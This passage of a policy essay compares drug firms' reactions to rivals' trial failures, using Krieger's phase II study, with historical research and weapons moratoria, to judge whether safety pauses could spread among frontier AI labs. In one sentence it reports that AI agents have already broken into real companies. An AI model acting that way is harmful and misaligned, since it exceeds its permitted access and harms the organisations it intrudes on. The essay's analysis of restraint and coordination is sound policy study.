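Krieger collected 10,639 projects, each one drug aimed at one disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger sorted each competitor's failure by whether it involved the same disease (the same market) and whether the failed drug acted on the same target in the body in the same way (the same technology). Krieger then compared projects whose competitors had recently failed with projects of the same age,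 for the same disease, whose competitors had not.

| How close the failed project was | Change in the rate at which firms dropped their own project, in the two quarters after the news |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | Up 109 per cent |
| Different disease, same technology | Up 17 per cent |
| Same disease, different technology | No significant change on average |

Drug companies took a close rival's failure mainly as a warning, although it also left them with one fewer competitor. In 2018, for instance, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat had failed. NewLink Genetics stopped a trial of a similar drug, citing epacodastat's failure, and Bristol-Myers pulled out of three trials.

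Two similar drugs might also fail at about the same time because they share a flaw, without either company learning from the other. Krieger checked for this by looking only at projects early in phase II, which were unlikely to have their own results yet, and found effects of about the same size. This is better evidence of one firm following another than anything available for the AI pauses of 2026, when the labs were also dealing with their own incidents.

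Even with this doubling, companies would drop few projects. On average, they dropped 1.2 per cent each quarter. If a close rival's failure raised that to about 2.5 per cent, roughly 5 in 100 projects would end within six months, compared with 2 or 3 otherwise. Krieger estimated that if firms had learned nothing from competitors, they would have abandoned only about 5 per cent fewer projects overall.

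Two further results bear on a race between AI labs. Companies with drugs in phase III, the larger trials that follow phase II, did not respond to competitors' failures in phase II, presumably because they trusted their own data more than news from a competitor that was behind them. A leading lab might ignore a shutdown at a weaker one for the same reason. In diseases with few competing projects, companies became more likely to continue when a rival with a different technology failed. With fewer competitors, the remaining companies gained more from losing one, and frontier AI also has few competitors.

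Frontier labs sell similar products and build them in similar ways, so they belong in the first row of the table, where the response was strongest. But the figure of 109 per cent is likely to be too high for AI, unless the law makes labs pay for the harm their models cause or stops them from selling dangerous ones. A drug that fails its trial usually doesn't work or isn't safe enough for regulators to approve, so a company with a similar drug expects to lose money by continuing. A dangerous AI model, however, can still sell very well, and its maker would bear only part of the harm.

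Drug companies also have ways to learn about each other's failures that AI labs lack. They have to register their trials publicly, and investors expect to hear when a major trial ends. Anthropic's summer pause, by contrast, stayed secret until it was mostly over.

### How frontier AI compares

| Case | Who had to stop | What they stood to lose | How clear the danger was | Whether outsiders could check | Common authority | How long the halt lasted |
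|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small field of laboratories | Months of research; later, large profits | Plausible but undemonstrated | Partly, through colleagues and publications | The NIH, for most American work | About seven months, then guidelines |
| Mirror life, 2024 | A few research groups | Little, except for work on mirror molecules | Severe in theory, untested | Partly, through grants and publications | None; several separate funders | Continuing in July 2026 |
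| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Three countries | Military advantage | Widespread alarm about fallout | Mostly, but not preparations | None | Nearly three years |
| Nuclear tests, 1985 | Mainly two countries | New weapons | Less visible, with tests underground | Mostly, except small tests | None | Almost 19 months, by one side only |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Several countries | Little, in American eyes | Clear | Hardly at all | None that could inspect | Lasting in the United States; secretly ignored by the Soviet Union |
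| Drug projects, 1997–2014 | Competing firms | Large investments | Measured in trials | Yes, through disclosure | Drug regulators | Usually permanent |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Several labs, mostly in two countries | Most of a lab's income and its place in the race | Real incidents, but disputed larger risks | Releases yes, training hardly | None for all labs | Weeks |

Of the conditions that help a halt spread, frontier AI best meets the one of having few parties. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, fewer than the number of laboratories that could do recombinant DNA work by the late 1970s. But this will matter less if models with published weights keep catching up to the most capable ones, because a halt among the leading companies would then leave out many others who could catch up.

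The evidence of danger from AI is better in one respect than the evidence Berg and his co-signers had in 1974. AI agents have already broken into real companies, while Berg's group had no accident to point to. Biologists still agreed to stop because they had little to lose by waiting a few months. An AI lab has far more to lose, so it will probably want stronger evidence before it stops.

On the remaining points, conditions for AI are worse than in the cases where restraint spread. Training is hard to check from outside, as the Soviet biological weapons programme was. The US government could become a common authority for American labs, but nobody has authority over both American and Chinese ones. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 suggests that rivals can stop without such an authority if each can detect most cheating and cares enough about getting the other to stop, but it collapsed once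 one side had something to gain by leaving.

Famous cases are a biased sample, so these comparisons need some caution. Historians write about Asilomar partly because the moratorium worked and the field became enormously important. If recombinant DNA had come to nothing, few people would know that Berg's laboratory once stopped alone and others went ahead. There must be many similar lone halts that were never recorded outside a laboratory notebook. The bias can also run the other way, because a technology that everyone quietly dropped leaves no disaster or dispute to remember, and nobody may count it as a case of restraint.

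Krieger's study is much less exposed to this problem, because the data include thousands of projects that no historian would have picked.
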